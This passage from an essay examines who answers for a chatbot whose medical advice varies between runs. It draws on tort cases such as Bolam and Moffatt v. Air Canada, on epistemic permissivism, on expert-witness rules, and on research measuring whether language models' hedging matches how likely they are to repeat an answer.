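Holding the chatbot to its words also does the woman little good if it keeps no record of them. If she complained about the answer "wait" in a new conversation, she would probably get only a fluent apology.

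### What could a company promise 100,000 people?

Suppose 100,000 people with the woman's history each ask once, and the true share of "restart" answers is 70%. About 70,000 will be told to restart and 30,000 to wait, and chance will rarely move either number by more than 300. The company therefore knows almost exactly how many people it will advise each way, but not which people.

The company could promise to stand behind every answer. If one course is right for all these patients, either 30,000 or 70,000 of the answers are wrong, and the company has committed itself to all of them. Suppose everyone follows the advice for a year and has strokes and bleeds at the rates in the PRESTIGE-AF trial. The trial was small, so the figures show only the scale. Of the 30,000 who wait, about 2,580 will have a stroke from a clot, against about 250 if they had restarted. Of the 70,000 who restart, about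 3,500 will have a new brain bleed, against about 570 if they had waited. Nearly all the stroke patients and most of the bleeding patients could argue that the other advice would have spared them. If the company had promised to compensate anyone whom the opposite answer would have saved, it would owe money to both groups.

A *maximum error rate* requires someone to decide what counts as an error, though it looks more manageable. The same 100,000 answers contain 30% errors if restarting is right, 70% if waiting is right, and none if both are acceptable. An average over many questions can also hide a high error rate on one of them. A service that answers 10 million medical questions a year and promises at most 2% errors is allowed 200,000 wrong answers. If restarting is right, this question accounts for 30,000 of those errors, and the company can keep its promise without changing anything for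 these patients.

The company can set a maximum rate of contradictory answers, and test whether its system stays within it, without knowing which answer is right. If it promises that no more than 5% of pairs of patients with the same facts will get opposite advice, the system must give the more common answer about 97.4% of the time, since 2 × 0.974 × 0.026 is roughly 0.05. About 2,600 of the 100,000 patients would still get the less common answer. If the system gives the same recommendation 116 times in a row, the company can be 95% confident that it meets the limit on that question, although a model that gives everyone the same bad advice would also pass.

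Löhr objects that a company's general responsibility for its product isn't addressed to anyone in particular, and promises about rates also have this defect. If one of the 2,600 patients complained, they would learn only that the company had kept its promise about the overall rate.

A company can promise each user that it will follow a set process. It could ask the chatbot each dangerous question many times before release, have clinicians examine the questions on which its answers split, and keep records that let it contact people after a mistake. If the company skipped the tests, any of the 100,000 users could complain, because each received an answer from an untested system. But a company can follow an elaborate procedure and still release a chatbot whose answers split 70 to 30. The process therefore needs a limit on contradictions, or some similar figure, so that a chatbot can fail the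 tests.

### Who answers under current law

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal in Canada held the airline responsible for its chatbot's answer to a customer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled, but another page of the site ruled out applications after the trip. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just a part of the airline's website. He awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

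The airline had to answer to one customer for one particular output, which Löhr thinks a company would often not have to do. He could reply that a refund enquiry is closer to ordering chocolate, where he accepts that the company is the principal. Moffatt's claim also succeeded on the ground of *negligent misrepresentation*, without any finding that the airline believed or asserted what the chatbot displayed. The customer must show that the company owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading and made negligently, and that the customer reasonably relied on it and lost something as a result. The standard is reasonable care, which resembles a promise about process more than a guarantee of every answer.

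Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the decision does not discuss whether another customer might have got a different answer. If the chatbot had stated the refund policy correctly in 70% of conversations, Moffatt would still have lost the same amount of money. The variation might even have helped to prove carelessness, because if the airline had asked the chatbot the question 20 times, the chance of never seeing the wrong answer would have been below one in a thousand.

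However, the decision is a poor guide to the woman's case. It comes from a small-claims body and does not bind other courts. Air Canada also sets its own refund policy, so it could have looked up the right answer, but there is no such policy to consult on whether the woman should restart.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes a duty based partly on the same tort. When people may rely on a system's recommendation for a consequential decision, its developer would owe them "epistemic metadata", such as confidence estimates, sources and explicit warnings of uncertainty. A developer whose interface presented a wrong recommendation with false certainty could be liable. If the interface disclosed the uncertainty and advised checking, a user who ignored the warning would share the fault. The split between 14 answers and 6 would suit such a disclosure, because the company can measure it and a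 patient cannot see it in a single answer. Yao also cites California's AB 316, which bars a defendant from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence on its own. Blaming the random draw would presumably not work as a defence either.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell went further in 2024. They found that European law places only limited duties on providers of language models to make their models' answers truthful, each tied to particular settings, and they argued for a broader duty. Such a duty would plainly cover Moffatt's refund. In the woman's case, it would apply more easily to the supporting claims, such as how much the drug cuts the risk of stroke, than to the recommendation itself, since neither "restart" nor "wait" is plainly false.

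Other proposals start from the law of fiduciaries, people such as doctors, lawyers and trustees who must put a client's interests ahead of their own. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) observes that conversational AI has no fiduciary duty today and argues that it should have one when designers make a chatbot resemble an adviser. In practice, the companies would bear this duty. It would forbid hidden conflicts of interest but allow honest mistakes, so contradictory advice alone would not obviously breach it.

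In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) derives a duty to investigate, which is more useful here. Developers who could detect a pattern of harm but fail to look for it would breach this duty, even if they could not have prevented the harm. Lange is concerned with damage that builds up over months, such as an assistant reinforcing a user's delusions, which may be visible in a developer's aggregate data but not in a single exchange. Contradictory advice is hidden in the same way, since each patient sees one sensible answer and only the company can see that 70,000 patients got one answer and 30,000 got another. But Lange limits the duties to extended relationships. Someone who has used an assistant for months and entrusted it with personal details would be covered, while a woman who asks one question might not be, even if both got the same answer.

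Regulators have begun to mention variation, mainly because it makes products hard to test. In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Digital Health Insights reports that these devices can produce different results from the same prompt. The FDA accepts that testing methods designed for software with "fixed outputs" may not suit them, according to RAPS's *FDA Seeks Feedback on Framework for Regulating GenAI Devices* (2026). The law firm Katten describes one alternative in *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a "competency assessment" modelled on the training of physicians, on the reasoning that nobody tests medical students on every situation they might meet.

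An examination of that kind could miss the problem. One device might answer the same 70% of the questions correctly every time and get the rest wrong, while another has a 70% chance of being right on every question. If examiners ask each question once, both devices score about 70%. The examiners have to repeat questions to tell them apart, which they would be unlikely to think of doing with a student.

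*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that the FDA's paper is neither draft nor final guidance and poses 26 questions for comment, so it does not require a particular level of repeatability. *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports that the agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. That would suit a commitment to process, provided the monitoring included asking the same question repeatedly. But the FDA oversees only products that meet the legal definition of a medical device, which a general-purpose chatbot may not.

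In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has tested AI devices with their makers in its AI Airlock programme. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* lists non-deterministic behaviour among the risks of language models, and adds that the manufacturer's intent does not always determine the output. Williams and Bayne similarly say that a chatbot's answer has no clear principal. The MHRA states that its report on the programme's second phase is not formal guidance.

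### With a professional in between, and without one

A professional who reviews an AI answer and adopts it becomes the principal it lacked, the person who stands behind it. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. Citing that opinion, the Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* holds that lawyers remain fully responsible for their client work whether or not they used AI to produce it. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, trace that responsibility to duties of competence, diligence, candour to the court and supervision of staff. Their main example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed a brief that cited six judicial opinions ChatGPT had invented. The judge sanctioned the lawyers after they continued to vouch for the cases.

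Once a lawyer has worked through an AI's draft and signed it, the opinion is hers, much as if she had found the argument in a textbook. She has seen the answer, can give reasons for it, and will be available to withdraw it if necessary. The AI might have produced a different draft on another run, but that need not matter, because the lawyer has used her own judgment before advising the client.

Adopting an answer in this way takes more than checking it for errors. A lawyer can look up whether a cited case exists, but she can't look up whether a judgment call is right. The expert who read opposite legal answers for Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found no unsound analysis on either side. A lawyer could therefore find every sentence of a draft sound and never learn that another run of the model would have produced an equally sound draft for the opposite conclusion. Her review would show that the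 advice was acceptable, but not that she would have chosen it. To make the judgment her own, she has to consider the other side, for instance by working through the question before she reads the draft or by asking the model to argue the opposite side.

Formal Opinion 512 suggests that a lawyer's experience with a tool can justify less checking. A critic in the National Law Review finds this inconsistent with the opinion's own description of these tools as "a rapidly moving target", since last week's experience may not predict today's reliability. Resampling is another reason for caution, because a tool that gave a good answer last week may give a different one today even if nobody has updated it.

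Doctors' attention also declines. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* warns against treating human oversight as a "fixed" safety control, because users may scrutinise a system less as they get used to it being accurate. Suppose the 100,000 patients ask doctors, who each consult the chatbot once, and that any doctor who thought the case through would advise restarting. If one doctor in five signs whatever the chatbot answers, 6,000 patients will still be told to wait because of a random draw. That is far fewer than 30,000, but each of those 6,000 will believe that a doctor weighed her case. Real doctors would also disagree with one another, but those who had thought the case through could at least explain their advice.

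Yao notes that in American cases about prescription drugs, a manufacturer can meet its duty to warn patients by adequately warning the prescribing doctor. That works only if a doctor receives the warning and acts on it, and the woman at her keyboard has no such intermediary. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA acknowledges in its discussion paper that functions patients use directly may need stronger controls, because people without expertise are less able to recognise errors. A line telling her to consult a doctor doesn't provide the missing intermediary, since the doctor may never hear about the conversation.

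For this patient, the company is the only party left to answer for the advice. It can owe her careful testing, an honest account of how much the answers vary, and compensation if it was negligent, but it can't give her the reasons of someone who holds the opinion. If she phones to ask why she should restart rather than wait, the company can honestly tell her how it tested the chatbot and that about three in ten patients like her got the opposite answer.

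## The view that an answer need only be professionally defensible

A hospital could say much the same about its doctors as the company says about its chatbot. Two competent cardiologists may give this woman opposite advice about her blood thinner, and nobody infers that one of them was careless or dishonest. A *defensible opinion* is one that a competent member of the profession could reasonably hold on the facts. On this view, a chatbot's answer only has to be defensible. If "restart" and "wait" are both defensible, all 20 answers meet the professional standard, even though they conflict.

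Doctors do disagree that much on hard cases. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) put 50 dilemmas to 25 doctors in the United States. Each dilemma offered two courses that reviewing physicians had accepted as plausible, such as holding a psychiatric patient against his will or discharging him. In 24 of the 50, no more than 70% of the doctors chose the same course. Two doctors picked at random would disagree about such a case at least 42% of the time, which is how often two patients with the woman's history get opposite advice from the chatbot. The researchers designed the cases to be hard, so the result doesn't show how often doctors disagree about ordinary patients.

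### How courts judge a doctor's opinion

English law has accepted this kind of disagreement since *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). Doctors had given John Bolam electroconvulsive therapy without a drug to relax his muscles, and the convulsions broke his pelvis. Some doctors used relaxants routinely, while others thought the drugs carried their own risk. The jury found for the hospital after the judge told them that a doctor is not negligent if he follows "a practice accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men", even if other doctors would disagree.

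Taken alone, the *Bolam* test would let a profession excuse any practice that enough of its members shared. The House of Lords limited the test in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), holding that a judge may find a body of professional opinion not to be responsible if it is "not capable of withstanding logical analysis". The Lords expected such findings to be rare, and made none in *Bolitho* itself.

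In *Sylvan Ebanks-Blake v Professor James Calder* (Lambert, 2025), Mrs Justice Lambert found a leading surgeon negligent even though another leading specialist testified that the surgeon's examination of the patient's ankle had been mandatory. Ebanks-Blake, a striker for Wolverhampton Wanderers, had broken a bone in his lower leg in 2013. The surgeon repaired it, but also examined the inside of the ankle, which had not been hurting before the injury. He removed scar tissue and loose cartilage, and made tiny holes in the exposed bone to encourage new cartilage. In *Three lessons from ex-footballer’s successful clinical negligence claim*, Talalay (2026) takes the case as a reminder that the court, not the expert, decides what standard a doctor must meet. He concedes that the expert's support was weaker than it looked, because it rested largely on the surgeon's own account of the scans.

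*Bolam* also governs which alternative treatments a doctor has to mention. In the UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the family of a man who died of a heart condition argued that his cardiologist should have told him about anti-inflammatory drugs, which some doctors would have prescribed. She had thought them unsuitable because he was not in pain and had no clear diagnosis, and a responsible body of doctors agreed with her. The court found no negligence. It gave the example of a doctor who reasonably considers four of ten possible treatments suitable. The doctor must explain those four, with their risks and advantages, but may leave out the other six even if competent colleagues would offer them.

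A doctor who considers waiting reasonable would therefore need to mention it alongside a recommendation to restart, while one who rules it out, with respectable support, need not. If a chatbot rules waiting out in some conversations but not in others, patients with the same history will hear about different options as well as get different recommendations.

American courts reach a similar result through the "two schools of thought" doctrine. In *Jones v. Chidester* (Papadakos, 1992), a patient blamed nerve damage in his leg on how his surgeon had used a tourniquet, and the expert witnesses disagreed about the technique. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that when competent medical authority is divided, a doctor has a complete defence if "in the exercise of his judgment" he followed a course that a considerable number of respected specialists advocate. It ordered a new trial because the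 trial judge had told the jury that a reputable and respected body of experts was enough, whatever its size. *Gala v. Hamilton*, a later Pennsylvania case, adds that one person's teachings do not make a school if nobody else has adopted them. Florida and Arizona require only a "respectable minority". An unusual recommendation could therefore be defensible in Florida but not in Pennsylvania, and a chatbot may not know where the patient lives.

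### Lawyers and the range of valid advice

American lawyers have similar protection when the law is unsettled. A lawyer is not liable for a mistaken view of a debatable point if she researched it and reached an informed judgment. Two Californian cases show the importance of this condition. In each, a divorce lawyer had failed to claim a wife's share of her husband's retirement benefits. In *Smith v. Lewis* (1975), the lawyer had not done adequate research, and the state's Supreme Court upheld an award of $100,000 against him. In *Davis v. Damrell* (1981), an appeal court cleared a lawyer who knew the cases and had concluded that a military pension was not shared property, which was a reasonable reading until later decisions went the other way.

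The legal scholar Claudia Haupt explains this tolerance in *Professional Speech* (2016). She describes professions as *knowledge communities*, whose members share a body of knowledge and accepted ways of testing and extending it. Clients consult professionals for that knowledge. Members can apply shared methods and still disagree, so the community supports a range of valid advice, within limits. Haupt's main concern is freedom of speech. On her account, malpractice law may penalise advice outside the range, but the state should be slow to dictate an answer within it.

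Chandak and colleagues' results suggest that 20 answers from a chatbot are a poor substitute for a small survey of doctors, even if the chatbot was trained on the profession's writings, so someone has to ask the profession itself whether an answer is defensible. The researchers put each dilemma to 12 models, ten times per model, and most models nearly always repeated a single choice, even on cases that split the doctors. How much a model's answers varied on a case had almost no relation to how much the doctors disagreed about it. The 14 to 6 split is therefore poor evidence that doctors are divided about this woman, and 20 identical answers would be poor evidence that they agree.

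### Can the same evidence support opposite conclusions?

Courts have a practical reason to tolerate a range of opinions, since judges and juries are badly placed to settle medical disputes. But the evidence could still support a single conclusion that half the specialists have missed. Anyone who thinks both of the woman's possible answers are fully reasonable needs a stronger claim, *epistemic permissivism*, the thesis that the same evidence can make more than one conclusion reasonable. The opposing thesis, *uniqueness*, is that the evidence always supports exactly one attitude to a question, though that attitude is sometimes suspended judgment.

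Permissivism concerns disagreements about the facts, such as how far a trial of 319 people applies to a woman of 74 whose first bleed has no known cause. Two doctors might instead agree on every probability and differ only over how much worse a bleed is than a stroke. That is partly a question of the patient's values, and it doesn't depend on the dispute over permissivism.

The philosopher Roger White argued against permissivism in *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005). Suppose a juror knows that the evidence makes it equally reasonable to believe that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent. She could study the evidence carefully and end up with one of these beliefs, or take a pill that gives her one at random. White sees no reason why studying the evidence would then be more likely than the pill to lead her to the truth. Forming a belief by taking a pill is absurd, so he concludes that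 the evidence cannot have permitted both beliefs.

Permissivists usually reply that a person's own standards settle what she should believe. Miriam Schoenfield develops this reply in *Permission to Believe* (2014). A person's standards are her ways of getting from evidence to belief, which she trusts to lead her to the truth. One cardiologist puts great weight on randomised trials, even small ones. Another relies more on what doctors know about why brain bleeds recur. Each has a reason to refuse the pill, because it might give her a belief that is mistaken by her own standards. White can still ask why a cardiologist trusts her standards over a colleague's if she admits that his are equally reasonable. Schoenfield answers that people have no neutral position outside all standards from which to choose among them. This is a fair description of how people reason, though it may leave a doctor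 uneasy about a colleague she respects.

This reply is harder to apply to a chatbot. The models that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested gave sound legal reasoning, but "weighed arguments or interests differently in different runs". A person's standards are supposed to fix that weighing. If a chatbot has standards, they presumably lie in whatever its training fixed, which is the same in every conversation. But training sets only the probability of each answer, and a random draw then picks one. So within the permitted range, the chatbot's answer is chosen at random, as with White's pill, but with uneven odds.

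We could instead say that each conversation has its own standards, which form as the model writes out its reasoning. A run that focuses early on preventing strokes and one that focuses on bleeding would then resemble two cardiologists with different standards. Each answer would follow from the standards behind it, but the standards themselves would be a matter of chance. White could ask why choosing standards by taking a pill is any better than choosing beliefs that way.

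Chance also shapes doctors' standards. Schoenfield's paper is largely about people who realise that they would hold different views if they had grown up or studied elsewhere, and a cardiologist may fear bleeding more than strokes because of the hospital where she trained. But her standards last beyond one consultation, unlike those an AI adopts for a single conversation. She will apply them to the next patient with this history, her colleagues can argue with her about them, and a patient who asks around before choosing a doctor can learn what sort of advice to expect.

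A defender of the chatbot might also say the case is so close that a single set of standards allows either answer. Philosophers call this *intrapersonal* permissivism, and it is more controversial than the claim that different people may reasonably disagree. A doctor who found the case that close could perhaps toss a coin, but she should tell the patient it was a tie. A chatbot that argues firmly for restarting hides the tie from the patient.

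### One adviser who gives both answers

When two cardiologists disagree, each holds one opinion and can tell the woman why the other's reasons didn't persuade them. If a single cardiologist told her to restart, and an hour later told another patient with the same history to wait, both patients would want an explanation. Both pieces of advice might be defensible, but the patients would complain that the doctor didn't seem to hold either view.

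The tests for negligence barely address this complaint. Under *Bolam*, a court compares one piece of advice with what a responsible body of doctors would accept. If both patients came to harm and sued, the court in each case would ask whether the advice that patient received had respectable support, and both claims would fail. Both the 14 answers and the 6 would also pass this test if we held the chatbot to the standard of a doctor.

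The contradiction could still matter as evidence that nobody exercised judgment. The Pennsylvania defence covers a doctor who chose "in the exercise of his judgment", and Justice McDermott's concurring opinion in *Jones v. Chidester* says it protects a doctor who uses the treatment that seems better to his knowledge and experience. On that wording, a surgeon who tossed a coin between two techniques might lose the defence even though both were accepted. The lawyer in *Smith v. Lewis* lost because he had not done the work that an informed judgment requires.

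Courts can also question the reasons a professional gives later. In the footballer's case, Lambert placed little or no reliance on the surgeon's evidence at trial, because he had absorbed his own expert witness's reasoning into his account. She relied on the letter he wrote on the day of the operation, in which his reason for looking inside the joint was that the cartilage might be unstable. At trial he accepted that the procedure made sense only if the damage was recent, and old damage can be unstable too. So he himself would no longer defend the reason he gave in 2013. Talalay explains that the court found negligence on two separate grounds: the surgeon's reasoning was unreasonable, and the procedures were not justified whatever his reasoning had been.

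Like the surgeon's letter, a chatbot's answer records the reasons given at the time, but resampling shows that those reasons don't fully explain the recommendation. *Bolam* was not designed for such evidence, because nobody can have a doctor decide the same case 20 times from the same starting point.

### The rule for expert witnesses

English courts have rules about advisers who change their minds, but these apply to expert witnesses. The Ministry of Justice's Practice Direction 35, on expert evidence in civil cases, requires an expert whose view on an important matter changes after the report to tell all the parties without delay. If the expert has significantly altered an opinion by the time the two sides' experts sign a joint statement, the statement must include a note explaining the change. Under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Guidance for the instruction of experts in civil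 claims* (2014), experts should also give their reasons for any change and say when an opinion is only provisional.

In the footballer's case, Lambert judged two experts' changes of position by the reasons for them. The claimant's radiologist at first saw no recent damage to the cartilage, but after meeting the other side's expert he accepted that there was some. The surgeon's barrister called him inconsistent, but Lambert took the change as a sign of objectivity, since such meetings exist to test experts' first views. The surgeon's radiologist emphasised the sharp edges of the damage in his report, then played down their importance in court for reasons that Lambert called "opaque", and she held that shift against him. A chatbot whose advice changes between conversations is in a worse position than either expert, because it has no reason to give for the change.

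Practice Direction 35 also has a rule on disagreement within a profession, which is more useful to patients. Where there is a range of opinion on a matter, paragraph 3.2(6) requires the expert's report to summarise the range and give reasons for the expert's own opinion. An expert who can give an opinion only with a qualification must state the qualification, and one who cannot reach a definite opinion, for example because information is missing, must say so.

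Experts who ignore the range risk losing the judge's confidence. In *JBX v Frimley Health NHS Foundation Trust* (Kinnier, 2026), the court had to set damages for a 17-year-old who had a catastrophic brain injury because of a hospital's admitted negligence. His lawyers wanted him to live in his own home with carers, and the hospital trust argued for residential care. Burges Salmon's *Expert witness view rejected* reports that the claimant's neuropsychiatric expert recommended a home without comparing the advantages and disadvantages of each arrangement. When counsel asked why, he answered that he would not consider any option that made the claimant unwell. The judge preferred the other side's expert and criticised the claimant's expert for not properly weighing the risks of each option. The law firm connects this criticism to paragraph 3.2(6).

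An answer to the woman that followed the same rule might read:

> Doctors disagree about cases like yours. Some would restart an anticoagulant, because without one you have a high risk of a stroke caused by a clot. In a trial of 319 people who had survived a bleed inside the skull, the drug cut the rate of these strokes from about 9 a year per 100 people to about 1. Others would wait, because the drug raised the rate of further bleeds from about 1 a year per 100 people to about 5. Some would suggest a procedure to close off the small pouch in the heart where most of these clots form. I would restart, because in that trial the drug prevented nearly two strokes for every extra bleed. But I don't know what caused your first bleed, and if your brain scan points to a cause that tends to recur, I might advise against restarting. I'd want your doctor to look at the scan before you start the drug.

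The first paragraph summarises the range, and the second gives an opinion, a reason for it and a qualification. On another run, the second paragraph might begin, "I would wait, because about half of the people who bleed inside the skull while taking these drugs die." Both versions would satisfy the rule. The contradiction between them would also be less harmful than one between a bare "restart" and a bare "wait", because both patients would learn the same options and figures and so have the information they need to disagree with the recommendation.

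This format makes the answer longer, and a frightened patient may skip to the words "I would restart". It also fits the woman's question better than it fits most others. A chatbot would be inventing a disagreement if it described a range of opinion on whether to take a child with a stiff neck and a high fever to hospital. The rule applies only "where there is a range of opinion", so the chatbot must first determine whether one exists, and variation in its own answers is a poor guide to that.

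An expert witness must also sign a statement that the opinions in the report are "my true and complete professional opinions". Someone who signs it without honestly believing it is true may face proceedings for contempt of court. The drafted answer has nothing equivalent. The woman learns from it that doctors disagree, but not that the chatbot itself would have recommended waiting in about three conversations out of ten. The rule doesn't require that disclosure, presumably because the people who wrote it assumed that an expert has one opinion at a time.

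### When one of the answers is indefensible

Varying answers can be defended only if every one of them falls within the professionally defensible range. Suppose that of the 20 answers, 14 recommend restarting, 5 recommend waiting, and 1 tells the woman to restart at double the usual dose to make up for the three months she has missed. No responsible body of doctors would support doubling the dose. The standard applies to each piece of advice separately, so the other 19 answers cannot excuse this one, just as a surgeon's good operations cannot excuse a negligent one.

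If 5% of answers are indefensible, then 5,000 of 100,000 patients with this history will receive one. A company that tests the question 20 times has a 36% chance of seeing no indefensible answers (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). It needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the rate is 1%, which still means 1,000 patients, it needs 299 runs. A doctor has to read all of the answers, because an indefensible one can be as fluent as the rest.

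The summary of opinion doesn't protect the woman either, because the model generates it by the same process as the recommendation. On a bad run it might include "Some doctors would double the dose for the first week", and she would have a false report of medical opinion supporting the dangerous advice. A doctor would notice the error, but the woman couldn't tell this summary from an accurate one without asking someone else.

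An answer can also give indefensible reasons for a defensible recommendation. Suppose one of the 5 answers advises waiting on the ground that anticoagulants hardly reduce strokes in people over 70. Careful doctors might also recommend waiting, but the reason is false. A court might find that the woman lost nothing by following the advice, since sound reasoning could have led to the same advice. But the false reason may harm her later. If her scan shows that another bleed is unlikely and her doctor offers her the drug, she may refuse it because she still believes it would not work.

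## The view that an answer should say how likely the system is to repeat it

The answer drafted for the woman in the style of an expert witness doesn't tell her how often the chatbot would have advised the opposite. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) propose that models convey this by how confident they sound. "I am confident" would mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" would mean that it might well give a conflicting one.

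Yona and colleagues reach this proposal by considering factual errors. A model's internal signals separate right answers from wrong ones only roughly, so a model that declines to answer when its confidence is low also withholds many right answers. In a simulation of a model that gets a quarter of its answers wrong, they found that cutting the error rate to 5% in this way would suppress 52% of the right answers. They would rather keep the doubtful answers and mark them as doubtful. They argue that nobody expects a doctor to know everything, and that people trust her because she distinguishes a diagnosis she is sure of from a hypothesis she is still testing.

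Yona and colleagues limit their argument to factual questions with a clear answer and set contested questions aside, so applying it to the woman's question goes further than they do. But the proposal has a practical advantage there, because people can test whether a chatbot would repeat its advice without knowing which advice is right. Each patient can also learn from a hedge how likely the chatbot is to repeat her own answer, which she can't learn from a company's promise about its overall rate of contradictions.

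### Confidence and decisiveness

The formula behind the proposal is two years older. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, break an answer into separate claims and compare two numbers for each. *Intrinsic confidence* is the share of resampled answers that agree with the claim, where an answer counts as agreeing unless it contradicts the claim. *Decisiveness* is how sure the claim sounds, which they define as the probability a reader would give to its being true, judging only by the wording. *Faithful uncertainty* is a match between the two, claim by claim. For an answer with *n* claims, the score is:

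faithfulness = 1 − (1/*n*) × Σ |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

The sum runs over the claims, and the bars mean that only the size of each gap counts. Take the recommendation to the woman as a single claim, with 70% of answers in favour of restarting:

| Answer | Decisiveness | Intrinsic confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Restart." | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| "Wait." | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
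| "Probably restart." | about 0.7 | 0.7 | about 1 |
| "Waiting might be right, but probably isn't." | about 0.3 | 0.3 | about 1 |

Too much hedging also lowers the score. If the chatbot wrote that there was only "a slight chance" that restarting was right, its decisiveness would be perhaps 0.1 and it would score 0.4.

The standard is demanding, as the last row of the table shows. When the random draws lead to "wait", the chatbot can be faithful only by sounding about 30% sure of it, which amounts to advising the woman to restart. If a chatbot met the standard perfectly, two patients with her history would both conclude that restarting was probably the better choice, whichever answer the draws produced, and most of the contradiction between their answers would disappear.

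To say how likely it is to repeat its answer, a model that is already writing "wait" must take account of the answers it didn't write. This is difficult because a model's confidence can rise steeply as it writes, as it did in the film question that Bigelow and colleagues examined. An estimate based on the finished text would then be far too high.

Averaging over claims can also let a long answer score well while hiding doubt about the one claim the woman will act on. Suppose an answer states four background facts without hedging, and the chatbot would repeat all four every time. The answer then says "restart", also without hedging. The gaps for the five claims are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.3, which average 0.06, so the answer scores 0.94.

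### How well models do

In 2024, Yona and colleagues estimated a model's intrinsic confidence in its answer to a factual question by sampling 20 more answers and having Google's Gemini Ultra model judge how many contradicted the first. Gemini Ultra also rated how decisively the answer was worded. They tested five Google and OpenAI models, all since replaced, on two sets of questions. Under ordinary instructions, none of the models hedged at all, even on questions where their answers varied a great deal.

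Their summary score is the *conditional mean faithful generation* score, or cMFG. To compute it, they sort a model's answers into bands by intrinsic confidence, average faithfulness within each band, and then average the bands. This gives a score of 0.5 to a model that always sounds certain, which would otherwise look faithful on easy questions because its answers to them hardly vary. The five models scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When the models were told to hedge if uncertain, only two of 20 results rose above 0.6, the highest being 0.70 for Gemini Ultra, and the hedges still bore little relation to which answers the models would repeat.

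Yona and colleagues (2026) score leading models at 0.5 to 0.7 and describe 0.5 as the score of a model whose decisiveness is independent of its confidence. A model that always sounds certain would score 0.5. But a model that made every claim sound 50% likely would be just as uninformative and would score 0.75, because its decisiveness would differ by an average of 0.25 from confidence levels spread evenly between 0 and 1. A score of 0.7 alone therefore doesn't show that a model hedges in the right places.

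*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with 16 models and ten sets of questions. Without special instructions, the models again scored around 0.5 or lower. The researchers then gave the models standing instructions that described them as good at sensing their own uncertainty and supplied examples of hedging phrases. This raised scores by up to 61%, and 83% of the time human raters preferred the resulting answers to those from a plain request for hedging. On one set of trivia questions, GPT-4o mini rose from 0.57 to 0.75. Since the uniform hedge also scores 0.75, some of that gain may come from hedging more often, whether or not the hedges fell on the answers that warranted them.

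Liu and colleagues also checked how closely the judge's ratings of hedging phrases matched people's. The correlation was only 0.21 for the 2024 method and about 0.67 for their own. This weakens the 2024 results for answers with hedges, but it hardly affects the finding that models answered without hedging by default, which needs no fine judgment about wording.

Training works better than instructions. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, had small open models attach a confidence number to every sentence, and rewarded them when the numbers matched the agreement among their own sampled answers. Models earned extra reward for also predicting how well their numbers would match. A second model then turned the numbers into hedges. On a revised score that covers only the range of confidence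 a model shows, results for confidence expressed in words rose from 0.60 to 0.82 for one 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.54 to 0.83 for another. With MetaFaith instructions, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70.

A model that hedged every answer equally could also do well on the revised score if its confidence stayed within a narrow range. Liu and colleagues, however, report similar success at every level of confidence, which uniform hedging could not achieve. The training used 2,000 trivia questions and carried over to mathematics and science, so the skill seems fairly general. But nearly all the tests used questions with a right answer. Nobody has shown that a model trained in this way would recognise that its own answers split 70 to 30 on whether to restart an anticoagulant.

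Another difficulty is that there may be no single measure of how confident a model is when it reasons at length before answering. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) estimated the confidence behind each step of a model's reasoning in three ways: by resampling the step, from the probabilities of its tokens, and from the model's internal activity. The three estimates often disagreed about the same text, and instructions that had helped other models mostly failed. Resampling would at least give the woman a figure she could understand, which is how often she would get this advice if she asked again.

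Words convey the chance of repetition poorly. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, considered whether models might use hedging phrases consistently in their own way, for example saying "perhaps" whenever their intrinsic confidence was 80%. Readers could learn a model's usage if it were consistent. For each of 13 models, Liu and Cohan calculated the average confidence behind each phrase on one set of questions and used it to predict the confidence behind the same phrase elsewhere. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by 0.11 on new questions from the same set and by 0.26 on other sets. "Probably" may therefore stand for quite different chances of repetition in an answer about anticoagulants and one about contract law, so a number would be safer.

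### Grades of confidence in tax advice

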